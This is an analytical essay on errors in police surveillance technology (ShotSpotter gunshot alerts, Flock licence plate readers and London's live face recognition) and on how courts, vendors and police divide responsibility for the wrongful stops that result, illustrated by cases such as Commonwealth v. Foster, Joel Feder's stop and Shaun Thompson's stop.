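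Foster got out and walked towards a house, while Towns moved around in the car and seemed to be grabbing things, "like, her purse". Powers ordered Foster to come back. Foster kept walking, and the officers drew their guns and handcuffed him on the ground. They found no weapon on him, but he smelled of alcohol and failed a sobriety test, and his licence was suspended. He asked the trial court to exclude the evidence, arguing that Powers lacked reasonable suspicion for the stop. The court refused and convicted him of drunk driving and driving while suspended.

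The alerts appear to have been right about the gunfire. According to the criminal complaint, police found spent casings beside the car and a pistol in Towns's bag, and she told them she had fired it by accident. The police had therefore handcuffed a man over shots that his passenger said she had fired. None of this could affect the ruling on the stop, which depended on the evidence at the hearing on Foster's motion about what Powers knew when he gave the order.

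The Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld the stop on 19 May 2026 by five votes to two. Writing for the majority in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Jamar Foster*, Justice Dougherty (2026) relied on a combination of two late-night alerts in a residential area, Powers's quick arrival, the absence of anyone else, and the pair's "furtive and evasive" behaviour. He wrote that none of these factors alone "may be sufficient". This suggests, without establishing a rule, that an alert does not by itself justify stopping whoever is nearby. He also declined to decide whether courts should treat an alert like an anonymous tip, which on its own does not justify a stop in Pennsylvania.

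The majority rejected one of the prosecution's arguments, that the stop took place in a high-crime area. Powers had said only that the neighbourhood had its "hot spots" and that this section had been one "in the past", which Dougherty considered too vague. Justice Mundy (2026) agreed with the result but not with this point. She thought Powers's experience patrolling the area was enough, and noted that Foster's own lawyers had repeatedly called it a high-crime area.

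In her dissent, Justice Donohue (2026) disregarded the factors she thought the evidence did not support. She argued that a passenger who reaches for her purse is not hiding anything, and that a driver who parks outside a house at 2 a.m. can be expected to walk towards it. She read the testimony as showing that Foster was already walking when Powers turned on his emergency lights. The majority read it the opposite way, because an appeal court must resolve such conflicts in favour of the side that won in the lower court.

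Donohue thought that left only Foster's closeness to the alert, which she believed the majority had exaggerated. Powers had testified that ShotSpotter takes 30 to 45 seconds to process a sound. At least 40 to 60 seconds had passed since the last shot, enough time for a shooter to leave or a car to arrive. Powers also testified that the address was accurate only to within 80 to 100 feet. Asked whether the shots could have come from the next block, he answered, "You would have to talk to a technician". Donohue accepted that someone found alone in a field just after a shot probably fired it, but said a densely populated street has many other possible sources. Dougherty replied that an arrival within a minute was very prompt and that reasonable suspicion does not require scientific certainty.

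Donohue's argument about location is more convincing than the majority's. The majority placed Foster at the "precise location" of the alerts, but the company counts an alert as accurate if it is within 25 metres, so in a row of houses an accurate alert may identify the wrong house. Her point about time is less decisive, since two people alone on a street a minute after gunfire are at least worth questioning. The disagreement is about whether police may detain them by force if they decline to talk. Justice Wecht (2026), who joined nearly all of her dissent, wrote that ShotSpotter can be a useful tool for investigators but cannot replace suspicion of a particular person.

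### Who had to prove the alert reliable?

In effect, nobody answered for ShotSpotter's accuracy in Foster's case. When a defendant challenges a stop in Pennsylvania, the prosecution must show that it was lawful. But the prosecutors offered no evidence of how often ShotSpotter is right about gunfire, and Foster's lawyer did not contest its accuracy at the hearing. The state then argued on appeal that it was too late to raise the issue. Dougherty noted that there was "no argument" that the alerts had been wrong, and even Donohue felt bound to assume that the gunshots were real.

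The court refused to take an officer's word that a neighbourhood was dangerous, but accepted an alert from a private company's system without evidence of the system's error rate. This follows from ordinary rules about which issues a court may consider, and it did Foster no obvious injustice, since he testified that he heard the shots himself. But it is a poor way to find out whether the system works. Future defendants can still challenge an alert if they do so early enough, but the vendor holds the recording and the reviewer's decision. Few defence lawyers will have the time or money to pursue that challenge in a drunk-driving case.

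The state also argued that an alert deserves more trust than an anonymous tip because the technology has "no human element" and so cannot lie. This argument is weak because an employee decides whether to publish each alert, and SoundThinking presents this review as one of the system's strengths. The reviewer has no obvious motive to lie about a stranger, which an anonymous caller might have, but can still mistake a firework for a gunshot.

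Earlier courts had avoided the question too. In *Commonwealth v. Raglin* (2018), a lower Pennsylvania court remarked that alerts seemed more reliable than anonymous tips, but it upheld the stop partly on other facts and did not rule on reliability. A federal appeals court in *United States v. Jones* (2021) and Wisconsin's supreme court in *State v. Nimmer* (2022) both upheld stops where police arrived quickly and found only one person. These cases all reached court because police had found evidence of some crime. When officers stop someone after an alert and then release them, that person has no charges to contest, so judges hear much less about those stops.

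### Where the microphones are

In 2024 the magazine WIRED analysed leaked records of more than 25,000 ShotSpotter sensor locations. Jannene reports that nearly 70% of residents of neighbourhoods with a sensor were Black or Latino, and that nearly three-quarters of those neighbourhoods had a non-white majority. None of Milwaukee's sensors were in majority-white neighbourhoods. A critic of the *Foster* ruling quoted by TribLive says that Pittsburgh's sensors are almost exclusively in majority-Black neighbourhoods.

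Edgeworth Economics, in *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago*, defends the placement of Chicago's sensors because it followed homicides and other gun crime. That is a legitimate reason, and people who live near frequent shootings have the most to gain from a fast response. They also suffer nearly all the harm from false alerts. The ACLU's *Commonwealth v. Foster Amicus Brief* (2024) argues that false alerts add to discriminatory stops and searches in places that police already patrol heavily.

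A map of alerts can't show whether a city has left microphones out of neighbourhoods with just as much gunfire. Researchers could check Chicago's speeding tickets against phone data, which showed how fast people drove on roads without cameras, but there is no similar record of bangs in neighbourhoods without microphones. The inspector general's figures also don't break stops down by race, so they don't show whether officers responding to an alert treat Black and white bystanders alike.

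In *Foster*, the county public defender's office in Pittsburgh also raised the concern that police tend to put sensors in areas they already call high-crime, so if courts accept an alert plus a high-crime area as grounds for a stop, the area adds little to the alert. The majority required evidence of current crime, which reduces that risk somewhat, at least in Pennsylvania.

### Michael Williams's year in jail

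In the most serious known case, prosecutors used an alert as evidence. On 31 May 2020, during the unrest that followed the murder of George Floyd, Michael Williams, then 64 or 65, gave his 25-year-old neighbour Safarian Herring a lift in Chicago. Someone fatally shot Herring. Williams said the bullet came through an open window, but police concluded that he had fired it inside the car, and they arrested him that August. Burke, Mendoza and colleagues reported in *Police jailed a man for murder; algorithm was key evidence* that the key evidence was a loud bang picked up by ShotSpotter's microphones. ShotSpotter had first classified the noise as a firecracker, according to case evidence quoted by The Root.

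Williams spent nearly a year in jail. In July 2021 a judge dismissed the case at the request of prosecutors, who said they had insufficient evidence. *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert* (WTTW News, 2026) reports that the city's contract already included a warning that in most cases police could not rely on the system to detect shots inside vehicles. Someone in the police department or the prosecutor's office should have known this before building a murder case around such a shot.

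In a statement, SoundThinking (2026) denies responsibility for the prosecution. It points out that police and prosecutors decide whom to arrest and charge, that officers arrested Williams nearly three months after the alert, and that the arrest report did not mention ShotSpotter. It also takes credit for his release, because it told prosecutors that the recordings did not support their theory of a shot inside the car. It adds that the defence had the same recordings and "failed to raise the issue". This last claim is at best incomplete, since the inspector general's report cites a brief filed in May 2021, two months before prosecutors dropped the case, in support of Williams's request for a hearing on the reliability of ShotSpotter evidence.

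Williams sued the city in 2022, but not the vendor. His lawyers' *Amended Civil Rights Class Action Complaint* (MacArthur Justice Center, 2022) also sought to represent everyone whom Chicago police had stopped or would stop while responding to an alert. In March 2026 WTTW News reported that the city would pay Williams $500,000. Williams had accepted the city's formal offer of judgment, and a city spokesperson said the judgment included no finding that the city was responsible. Chicago's council must normally approve any settlement above $100,000, but this procedure avoided a vote. The city had separately agreed to pay $90,000 to two men who said police had improperly stopped them because of alerts.

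Williams received compensation, so in Bovens's terms there was liability, but there was very little accountability. No one had to explain, at a trial or in a council debate, why police and prosecutors had relied on the sensors for something the contract warned against.

### Chicago votes to bring the sensors back

Mayor Brandon Johnson said he ended the contract because the system was unreliable and led to overpolicing in Black and Latino neighbourhoods. He also blamed it for the death of Adam Toledo, a 13-year-old whom an officer shot in March 2021 while responding to an alert. The council twice tried to reverse his decision.

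In an advisory vote in Chicago on 3 November 2026, 72.5% of voters supported restarting gunshot detection, according to unofficial results in CBS News' *Chicago voters back tax hike on millionaires, return to gunshot detection technology* (2026). The question asked about technology "that informs first responders when gunshots are detected", according to FOX Chicago's *Chicago ballot question results* (2026), and did not mention ShotSpotter, false alerts, cost or stops. A more balanced question might have drawn less support, but the margin is too wide to dismiss.

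The evidence on whether the technology saves lives is mixed. FOX Chicago's *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* (2026) quotes an alderman who cites a University of Chicago estimate that it saves 85 lives a year, but the inspector general's report describes a study of 68 large counties that found no significant effect on gun homicides. In the first nine months of 2025, after the shutdown, homicides fell by about 32% in the areas that had previously had sensors. Fatal shootings fell by about as much across the city that year, so the decline is weak evidence of the sensors' effect. A fast alert helps only if officers are free to respond. In May 2023, ShotSpotter detected the shots that killed Areanah Preston, an off-duty police officer, but police took more than half an hour to arrive, according to the Chicago Tribune's *With ShotSpotter staying in Chicago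 for the time being, dispute continues* (2024).

On 18 November the council voted 43 to 7 to demand a new contract within 30 days. CBS News, in *Chicago City Council seeks to force Mayor Brandon Johnson's hand on replacing ShotSpotter* (2026), called the vote largely symbolic, because officials who miss the deadline need only explain themselves in writing. Johnson replied that he would test the technology first. CBS News reported in *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* (2026) that the city now plans to let every shortlisted company, including SoundThinking, take part in the trial.

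The city's tender requires a system that covers all of Chicago and is 95% accurate. Citywide coverage would end the concentration of microphones in certain districts. ShotSpotter already meets the accuracy requirement if the city counts every alert without a complaint as correct. The trial will be informative only if officials decide beforehand how to classify an alert when officers find nothing.

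## Licence plate readers: five kinds of error and who made them

Unlike a gunshot sensor, a licence plate reader gives police a plate number, which an officer can compare with the plate on the car ahead before stopping anyone. This check makes some errors easy to catch, and often makes it possible to establish later who should have caught them.

The leading American vendor is Flock Safety, whose cameras are usually mounted on roadside poles. The company says it operates in 49 states and works with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies, according to CBS News' *Flock cameras wrongly flag plates as stolen*. Flock claims more than 20 billion plate readings a month in its marketing material.

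### From a photograph to a match

A licence plate reader photographs a passing car and records the time and place. Software finds the plate in the image, picks the most likely letter or digit for each character, and searches a hot list for the result. Most police forces draw their hot lists from the FBI's National Crime Information Center database, and many add state or local lists.

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) describes three lists of plates that the city's police use. Agencies across California add plates to a state list, and each entry stays until the agency that added it removes it. Entries on the county sheriff's list do not expire automatically either, but entries that city officers add by hand to their own list expire after three days.

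When a plate matches, an alert appears on the computer in the patrol car. In Los Angeles, the alert does not immediately give the reason for the listing, so the officer has to look it up. Officers often respond with a "high-risk" stop, in which they call for backup, draw their weapons and order the driver out. The department's policy requires them to try to verify the alert first, but what they need to verify depends on the kind of error.

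| Error | Who makes it | Would comparing the alert with the car's plate reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misread plate | The vendor's software | Yes |
| Wrong or incomplete list entry | The agency that made the entry, or whoever reported the plate | Sometimes |
| Stale list entry | The agency that should have removed it | No |
| Correct sighting treated as proof of guilt | The investigating officer | No |
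| Innocent journey flagged as "suspicious" | Whoever defined the pattern | No |

The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) collected at least 27 cases since 2018 from news reports and court records. The institute is a law firm that represents residents suing two cities over their plate readers. It attributes about a third of the mistakes to machines and the rest to people who entered wrong information or misinterpreted what they saw. In nearly two-thirds of the cases, officers pointed guns at innocent people before realising the mistake. The list has since grown to 37 incidents. It cannot be used to calculate an error rate, and it may overrepresent stops at gunpoint, which are more likely than others to make the news.

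### Misread plates in Toledo and Roseville

On 11 April 2024, a Flock camera in Toledo, Ohio, flagged Brandon Upchurch's red Dodge pickup as stolen. The stolen plate belonged to a tan Chevrolet Malibu. The Institute for Justice says the camera had misread a 7 as a 2. The two plates printed in Atlanta Black Star's *‘Get the… Off Me!’* (2025) differ in three digits, possibly because the outlet transposed two digits.

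Upchurch's lawsuit alleges that Officer Adrian Wilson pointed a gun at him without comparing the plates. Wilson then read the truck's real number to a dispatcher while calling for backup. According to the complaint, he knew by then that the number did not match, but continued because he thought Upchurch's behaviour suggested "something more to the situation". He allegedly told the other officers that Upchurch was not complying, but did not mention the plate. Wilson then released a police dog, which bit Upchurch. Police said Upchurch had refused to get on the ground, while Atlanta Black Star reports that he was about to kneel.

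If the complaint is accurate, this was a clear commission error in Skitka's sense, since the plate, colour and type of vehicle all failed to match the alert. It also shows how a stop can lead to charges even after the original reason for it no longer holds. Police charged Upchurch with obstruction and resisting arrest, and Wilson added a third charge three months later. None of the charges remained after August 2024.

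The police department's internal investigation cleared Wilson's use of the dog, but he received a reprimand for failing to "visually verify" the plate, according to WTOL's *Toledo police say investigation into K-9 use during traffic stop*. Upchurch sued Wilson and the city in April 2025, alleging among other things that the city had failed to train its officers. He later agreed to a settlement. Atlanta Black Star's *‘What Is All You Doing, Man?’* reported that the settlement still needed the city council's approval, but did not give the amount.

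In Roseville, California, officers appear to have caught far more misreads than this. The Roseville Police Department reviewed 1,427 Flock alerts about stolen vehicles or felonies and found that 1,011 (71%) were misreads. The department says none of these led to a stop or an arrest. A dispatcher first compares the photograph with the listed plate and asks the agency that listed the plate whether it still wants the car. Officers must then read the physical plate themselves and confirm it aloud with the dispatcher.

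These are the department's own figures, and its records suggest that the checks became tiresome. Carscoops' *This California City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* reports that the alerts dated from 2023 and 2024, and that in one case the software repeatedly flagged the same innocent driver because it misread a 9 as an 8. *Rules Of The Road*, a commentary on the case by the consultancy Forrester, quotes a dispatch supervisor who said of a known false match, "we have it memorized". Memorizing the plate protected the driver only while someone who remembered it was on duty.

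### How 93% and 71% can both be true

Flock has given several accuracy figures. The Institute for Justice cites a claim that the cameras correctly capture 93% of passing plates. Forrester cites 96% under optimal conditions, and Jalopnik's *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras* cites 99%. These figures cover all the plates a camera reads, while Roseville's 71% covers only the readings that set off an alert.

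Most misread plates go unnoticed because they match nothing on the hot list, and few correctly read plates match either, since few passing cars are stolen. In the earlier example of a million scans with 100 real targets, a camera that misreads 7% of plates would misread about 70,000. If one misread in 350 happened to match a listed plate, police would receive 200 false alerts and 93 true ones, so 68% of the alerts would be wrong, close to Roseville's figure.

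This does not prove that Roseville's cameras read 93% of plates correctly. Flock told reporters that the city had older cameras, mounted higher and further from traffic than the company recommends.

By the same arithmetic, nearly all misreadings would affect nobody, which weakens a common criticism based on their total number. Jalopnik multiplies a 1% error rate by 20 billion scans and gets 200 million mistakes a month, and the Institute for Justice uses the 93% figure to get more than a billion.

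The share of stops that are mistaken would be more useful, but the institute found only one place that regularly publishes such figures, the Chicago suburb of Oak Park. In a typical reporting period there, police released the driver because of data problems in a third or more of the stops prompted by Flock alerts. Oak Park cancelled its contract in August 2025.

### An incomplete entry: Joel Feder in Minnesota

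Joel Feder, who writes about cars for the website The Drive, had a Range Rover on loan from its maker. On 28 June 2026, he and his wife returned to it outside a shop in Plymouth, Minnesota, and reversed about two feet before four police cars boxed them in because officers wrongly believed the plate was stolen. Four organisations had contributed to the mistake, beginning with one in California.

**The reporting police.** Someone had lost a different New Jersey plate from the same company's fleet during a photo shoot in the Los Angeles area. Its number was 34 03 DTM, with the 03 in much smaller type, but the national record listed it as 34 DTM. Plymouth police and Feder at first attributed the entry to the Los Angeles police. The Drive's *I Reported on Flock’s Cameras. Now I’m One of the System’s Mistakes* later identified the county sheriff's department, which had not answered The Drive's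 questions. The Plymouth Police Department's *Incident Report* (2026) leaves open whether the caller or the person taking the report dropped the two digits. According to The Drive, police file lost plates as stolen because a thief might find and use them.

**The national database.** The FBI's system accepted the incomplete number on 24 June and made it available to police across the country. The Drive says only the agency that made an entry can correct it, so Plymouth's officers could clear Feder in their own records but could not stop other towns' cameras from flagging him.

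**Flock.** Flock's software treated Feder's plate, 34 10 DTM, as a match because it contained all the characters in the entry. It would have done so even if the 10 had been full size. Joshua Thomas, the company's chief communications officer, said the software had worked as intended. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his explanation that police want an alert even for a partial match because they sometimes have only part of a plate. Thomas apologised to Feder but told him that the steps leading to the stop were "riddled with errors of humans making mistakes".

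**Plymouth police.** Officer Max Ganshyn checked the national database, which returned a lost plate. But he had typed in 34 DTM, the number from the alert, instead of the number on the car, so he was checking the faulty entry against itself. The officers then found the Range Rover parked and empty and waited for the driver to return. They had time to read the rear plate, and Flock had sent them a photograph of it. Feder (2026) says in *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over ‘Stolen’ Plates* that the 10 was clearly legible in that photograph. The police chief, Eric Fadden, apologised and admitted that his officers had missed the 10, but said that they had otherwise followed procedure and that Flock had done its job.

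Partial matches are useful when a witness remembers only half a plate, but alerts could label them as partial, and Flock controls what its alerts display. When Feder suggested such a label, Thomas called it "fair feedback". Flock's chief executive told Fortune (2026) that "Local communities, not Flock" decide how they share data, which offences they include and how long they keep records. That is reasonable for those settings, but it does not cover a failure to distinguish a partial match from a complete one.

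Fadden argued that an officer behind Feder at a traffic light could have missed the small 10 and stopped him without Flock. That is true, but the officer would have had to come across that car by chance. With the cameras, one faulty entry put every car in the company's fleet with a similar plate at risk of being stopped. Ganshyn told Feder that police were tracking four other such cars in Minnesota that week. Soon afterwards an officer stopped another motoring journalist, Tim Esterdahl, in a Range Rover with the plate 34 08 DTM. Esterdahl had read Feder's story and could explain the problem, but the officer still kept him for an hour.

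### Stale entries in Los Angeles

Comparing plates does not help if the list is out of date. The Los Angeles inspector general reviewed alerts from the cameras inside about 1,500 patrol cars in August and September 2025. Officers marked 161 alerts as accurate matches even though investigation showed that the vehicles had not been stolen. Alerts led police to recover 337 stolen vehicles over the same period, roughly two for every wrongly listed car.

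The report mentions cars that stay on a list after their owners recover them, but it does not say how many of the 161 entries were out of date. According to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*, the police department blamed the timing of updates "outside of the Department's control", such as delays by another police force or an owner. This may well be true of many entries. It also means that the officers who make the stops, and the department that pays if a court finds a stop unlawful, often depend on a clerk elsewhere who suffers no consequence for forgetting to remove a plate.

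404 Media's headline and article go further than the audit, which counted alerts rather than drivers pulled over. The number of wrongful stops is unknown because the department did not record it properly. The software in the patrol cars lets officers choose only one outcome from a list and records "no action taken" if they choose nothing. When several officers respond to the same car, each may enter a different result. The cameras on patrol car roofs, from another vendor, record no outcome. The inspector general recommended a standard way of documenting every stop that begins with an alert.

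The department let its agreement with Flock lapse soon after the audit. But the 161 alerts came from cameras made by another company, Axon, so changing vendors will not by itself remove stale entries from the lists.

### Whether the readers are less biased

Police sometimes argue that plate readers make stops fairer. FCPS, a Colorado police agency, says in a presentation that Flock's system reduces human bias by collecting objective data. This is plausible for one part of the process, because an officer who types in plates by hand can choose which drivers to check, while a camera checks every plate it can read.

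But people still decide where the cameras go. In Los Angeles, the police bought only 60 of the 298 pole-mounted cameras. Two council districts paid for 139, homeowners' associations donated the money for 49, and Flock lent 50 to Pacific Palisades after the fires of January 2025. Chicago, by contrast, concentrated its gunshot sensors in areas with many shootings. A neighbourhood that can pay for its own cameras gets more alerts about stolen cars and more false alerts about passing drivers. The 1,500 in-car cameras go wherever commanders send patrols.

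Officers also decide how to carry out the stop. Feder, who is white, said officers had their hands on their guns, but they did not draw them. Upchurch, who is Black, faced drawn guns and a dog over a similar mistake. These two cases do not show that race made the difference, because they involved different departments and Toledo police say Upchurch disobeyed orders. One officer told Feder that police in neighbouring Minneapolis would "definitely" have drawn their guns. The Los Angeles audit found that officers used high-risk tactics in 46 of 68 stops that ended in arrests, but it did not compare drivers by race or examine the tactics used on drivers who were let go. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the stops are as even-handed as the camera's alerts.

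### A correct sighting treated as proof

A licence plate reader can identify the right car and still help police accuse the wrong person. In September 2025, Sergeant Jamie Milliman visited Chrisanna Elser's home in Denver and accused her of stealing a $25 package from a doorstep in Bow Mar, a nearby town of fewer than 900 people. Denverite's *Police used Flock cameras to accuse a Denver woman of package theft* (2025) describes the doorbell video of their conversation. The town's Flock cameras had recorded her car there between 11:52 and 12:09, around the time of the theft. Milliman also told her that she had driven through 20 times in the past month.

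Elser had been visiting her tailor for a fitting. Milliman said he had video from the victim's home showing her stealing, but he refused to let her see it because she denied the theft. He issued her a summons for petty theft and told her he was "100% sure". Elser collected images from the tailor's shop and footage from her own car, which showed her passing through town without stopping at the victim's home. It took her two weeks of calls and emails to get the summons withdrawn, according to Denver7's *Denver woman files federal lawsuit claiming Flock cameras were misused*.

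Elser's case seems to have begun when police searched stored sightings after the theft, without any hot-list alert. The sighting placed her among the people in town at the right time but could not show which of them took the package, and 20 trips through a town near her home were hardly evidence of theft. Milliman made the reasoning error, but the precision of the camera record may have made his conclusion feel more certain than it was.

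In October 2026 Elser sued Milliman, his police chief, the towns of Bow Mar and Columbine Valley, and Flock. The lawsuit seeks class-action status and alleges that tracking drivers without a warrant violates the Constitution, according to KUNC's *Denver woman sues police, Flock Safety after being falsely accused*. The towns declined to comment. Flock replied that its system had "accurately identified the location" of Elser's car and that police were responsible for interpreting that information, as CBS News' *Colorado woman falsely accused of package theft sues Flock* reports. This is a good answer to the complaint that police accused the wrong woman, but her broader claim is about collecting the records at all, and it would remain even if every camera were accurate and every officer careful.

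Similar mistakes have had worse consequences. The Institute for Justice describes how San Diego police searched for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking, using Flock software that recognises a vehicle's make and colour. The software found a different red Alfa Romeo, which had been five miles away at the time of the crime. Police arrested all three people inside, and one spent nearly a month in jail.

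### Journeys that software calls suspicious

Police have also begun to receive alerts about cars that are not on any list. In a report published on 26 October 2026, Jay Stanley of the ACLU describes software that searches drivers' travel histories for patterns it classifies as suspicious. The software combines sightings from many cameras to determine which routes a car takes and how often it visits a place. Tom's Hardware's *Police reportedly pulling motorists over* summarises the report, including the account of a woman who said an officer stopped her on a cross-country trip because a system had flagged her movements.

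Stanley expects such systems to flag far more innocent people than criminals. His report relies on individual incidents and does not measure an error rate, but the base rates support him. Few drivers are smuggling anything, and many people make unusual journeys for ordinary reasons, such as a sick parent or a new job. An officer can check a stolen-plate alert by calling the agency that listed the car, but there is no equivalent check for a "suspicious" journey, so it is hard to tell which of these alerts are false.

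These stops are also hard to challenge. Stanley says officers who receive such an alert may look for a minor traffic violation to justify a stop, and that some have concealed the real reason. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a traffic violation makes a stop reasonable under the Fourth Amendment whatever the officer's real motive. A driver who receives a warning for drifting over a lane marking may never learn that software flagged her car, and a court may have no reason to ask how it did so.

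### When officers must check the plate

The best-known American ruling on plate-reader stops is *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. One night in 2009, a reader on a San Francisco patrol car misread a 3 on Denise Green's plate as a 7. That number belonged to a stolen grey GMC truck, but Green was driving a Lexus saloon. The photograph was too poor to read, and the officers with the camera could not follow her. They radioed the number to a dispatcher, who confirmed the theft, but, as in Plymouth, the check used the wrong number.

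A sergeant who had heard the radio messages then saw Green's car. He assumed his colleagues had verified the plate and did not read it in full himself. Officers ordered Green out at gunpoint, made her kneel and handcuffed her. A trial judge ruled for the city, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. It held that a jury could find the sergeant lacked reasonable suspicion, because he could easily have confirmed the alert but had not. It also denied him qualified immunity at that stage.

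*Green* gives officers in those states a good reason to read the plate, but it did not declare every unverified stop unlawful, and courts in Ohio or Minnesota do not have to follow it. It is also of little use to the driver of a recovered car that is still on the list, because the officer can compare every character, find a perfect match and reasonably conclude that the car is stolen.

### Why careless records seldom affect a criminal case

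When police violate the Fourth Amendment, American courts can exclude the evidence they found. This exclusionary rule exists mainly to deter police misconduct, since officers gain little from an illegal search if prosecutors cannot use the results. The Supreme Court has been reluctant to apply the rule to database errors.

In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), Phoenix police stopped Isaac Evans for driving the wrong way on a one-way street. Their computer showed a warrant for his arrest, so they arrested him and found marijuana. A court had cancelled the warrant 17 days earlier, but the record remained, apparently because court staff had not told the police. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence. It reasoned that excluding evidence would not make court clerks more careful, because they have no stake in criminal investigations. It also found that the officer had reasonably relied on the computer.

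*Herring v. United States* (2009) extended this approach to errors made by police staff. An investigator in Alabama asked whether there was a warrant for Bennie Herring, and a clerk in a neighbouring county found one on her computer. The investigator arrested Herring and found methamphetamine and a pistol. Within 15 minutes the clerk discovered that the warrant had been withdrawn five months earlier. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence by five votes to four, because the mistake was isolated negligence and not part of the arrest. It said that courts could still exclude evidence obtained through deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, or in some circumstances through "recurring or systemic negligence".

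The majority argued that a small improvement in record-keeping did not justify letting a guilty person go free. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, argued that the threat of losing evidence would encourage police forces to maintain their databases properly, much as the threat of a lawsuit encourages employers to supervise their staff. Her argument has grown stronger as police have connected more lists to more cameras. In *Herring*, an investigator had to ask about one man, whereas an outdated plate entry can now set off alerts in every town the car passes through.

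A defendant could argue that a police force's list is so unreliable that its errors are systemic. He would need evidence of how often they occur, who caused them and whether anyone tried to fix them. Los Angeles could not even count its wrongful stops, so a defence lawyer in a single case would struggle to produce that evidence.

The exclusionary rule also doesn't help people like Feder, because police found no evidence against him for a court to exclude. He would have to sue, but an officer's reasonable reliance on a bad entry can defeat a federal claim, and the agency that made the entry may be in another state. The people most clearly wronged by a careless entry can therefore find it hardest to hold anyone responsible.

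### What the vendor promises in its contract

In January 2025 the Los Angeles police signed an agreement with Flock for the 50 cameras on loan in Pacific Palisades. According to the inspector general, the agreement makes the city and its users responsible for "all acts and omissions" relating to the captured data. It has no provisions for data breaches or other liability caused by Flock. The inspector general's summary of the terms covers data use, liability, insurance and operation, and mentions no guaranteed level of accuracy. The police chief and Flock's lawyer signed the agreement, but the space for the city attorney's approval was blank.

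Such terms mainly settle whether the vendor or the city pays. They do not prevent someone like Upchurch, who never signed them, from suing Flock, but he would need a legal claim that applies to a private company. Elser's case will test one such claim. The terms do make it harder for a city that pays for a wrongful stop to get the vendor to contribute. Without an agreed standard of accuracy, the city may also struggle to argue that a camera's frequent misreads breach the contract.

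The inspector general recommended that the city's civilian police commission approve every future agreement with a plate-reader vendor, including those that involve no payment. The inspector general also recommended that these agreements set enforceable requirements for data security, privacy, access, retention and auditing, but did not include accuracy in that list.

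## Live face recognition on London's streets

An officer can check a licence plate against a listed number character by character, but an officer who receives a face recognition alert has to judge how closely two faces resemble each other, usually while the person is walking past. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) first used live face recognition in 2016 and now uses it several times a week. In *High Court to Hear Landmark Legal Challenge Against Police Live Facial Recognition*, Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns against the technology, counts nine deployments between 2020 and 2022 and 231 in 2025. Parliament has never passed a law specifically about live face recognition, so most of the detailed rules come from the Met's own policy.

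### From the watchlist to the stop

Officers first compile a watchlist of people they are looking for, such as suspects, people wanted by the courts and missing people. Software from the Japanese company NEC converts each person's photograph into a set of numbers describing the face. Between September 2024 and May 2025 the lists averaged 15,537 people, according to the High Court judgment on the Met's policy, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026).

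Police then set up cameras in a public place, usually on a van, with signs to warn passers-by. The software converts each passing face into numbers in the same way and scores its similarity to the faces on the list. The threshold for an alert was 0.6 until June 2024 and has been 0.64 since 25 July that year. If no score reaches the threshold, the software immediately deletes the numbers and blurs the face in the video that officers watch.

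Specially trained officers compare the two images and decide whether to approach the person. Under the policy, an alert must not lead automatically to a stop and is not enough by itself to justify an arrest, search or detention. But the "general expectation" is that officers will speak to the person unless the comparison gives them a reason not to.

### Shaun Thompson and his brother

On 23 February 2024, Shaun Thompson was going home from a shift with Street Fathers, a volunteer group that tries to keep young Londoners out of violence. As he passed the Met's cameras near London Bridge station, the software matched him to his brother. The brother had been accused of seriously injuring Thompson, and a court had later issued a warrant for him for breaching bail.

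Officers told Thompson that he was a "wanted man". When he asked what for, they said they were there to find out, according to his account in Ball's *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (2026). The High Court judgment records that the officers doubted he was the man on the watchlist. They still questioned him, made him prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* adds that they inspected him for scars and tattoos and kept him for over 20 minutes, although he had shown them several identity documents. Ball puts the stop at 30 minutes. The officers let him go after checking his brother's record on the national police computer and seeing a photograph of his passport on his phone.

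The software's role ended with the alert. The watchlist entry was for the right man, and brothers often look alike, so the high score fairly reflected their resemblance even though the match was wrong. The system might not have flagged Thompson at today's threshold, but that depends on his exact score, which the judgment does not give.

The officers decided everything that followed. They noticed signs that the match was wrong, so they did not simply trust the machine, as people do in Skitka's commission errors. But they left it to Thompson to disprove the match. His brother's record helped settle the matter, and the officers could presumably have checked it before demanding Thompson's fingerprints.

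Thompson took legal action in May 2024, and the Met later paid him a settlement. In return he withdrew the part of his claim about the stop, so no court ruled on whether the officers had acted lawfully.

The Met also rewrote its policy. According to the judgment, it decided on a review in March 2024, three weeks after the stop and two months before the claim, though Big Brother Watch says the lawsuit led the Met to promise one. The new policy took effect that September. Big Brother Watch says it removed broad categories that had allowed police to list victims, people at "risk of harm" and associates of other people on the watchlist. Police can still list a vulnerable person or a victim of serious crime, but only if they have specific intelligence that the person is likely to be near the cameras.

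### Ten false alerts in three million faces

Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Met's cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (2025). Officers did not stop four of the ten people, spoke to each of the other six for less than five minutes, and arrested none of them. The deployments led to 962 arrests, including 549 of people wanted by the courts, as Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reports.

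South West Londoner, a local news site, calculated from deployment records that false alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. At that rate, ten false alerts would mean roughly 2,000 alerts in total, about half of which led to an arrest. Many of the others were probably correct too, because the watchlists include people who are not wanted for arrest but must obey court orders, such as registered sex offenders. Officers stop them to check that they are complying.

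These figures are more reliable than ShotSpotter's accuracy rate, which counts every alert without a complaint as correct. The Met's officers speak to most of the people the system flags and usually find out who they are. But the figures don't show how many people on the watchlist walked past undetected, so the number missed because of the higher threshold is unknown.

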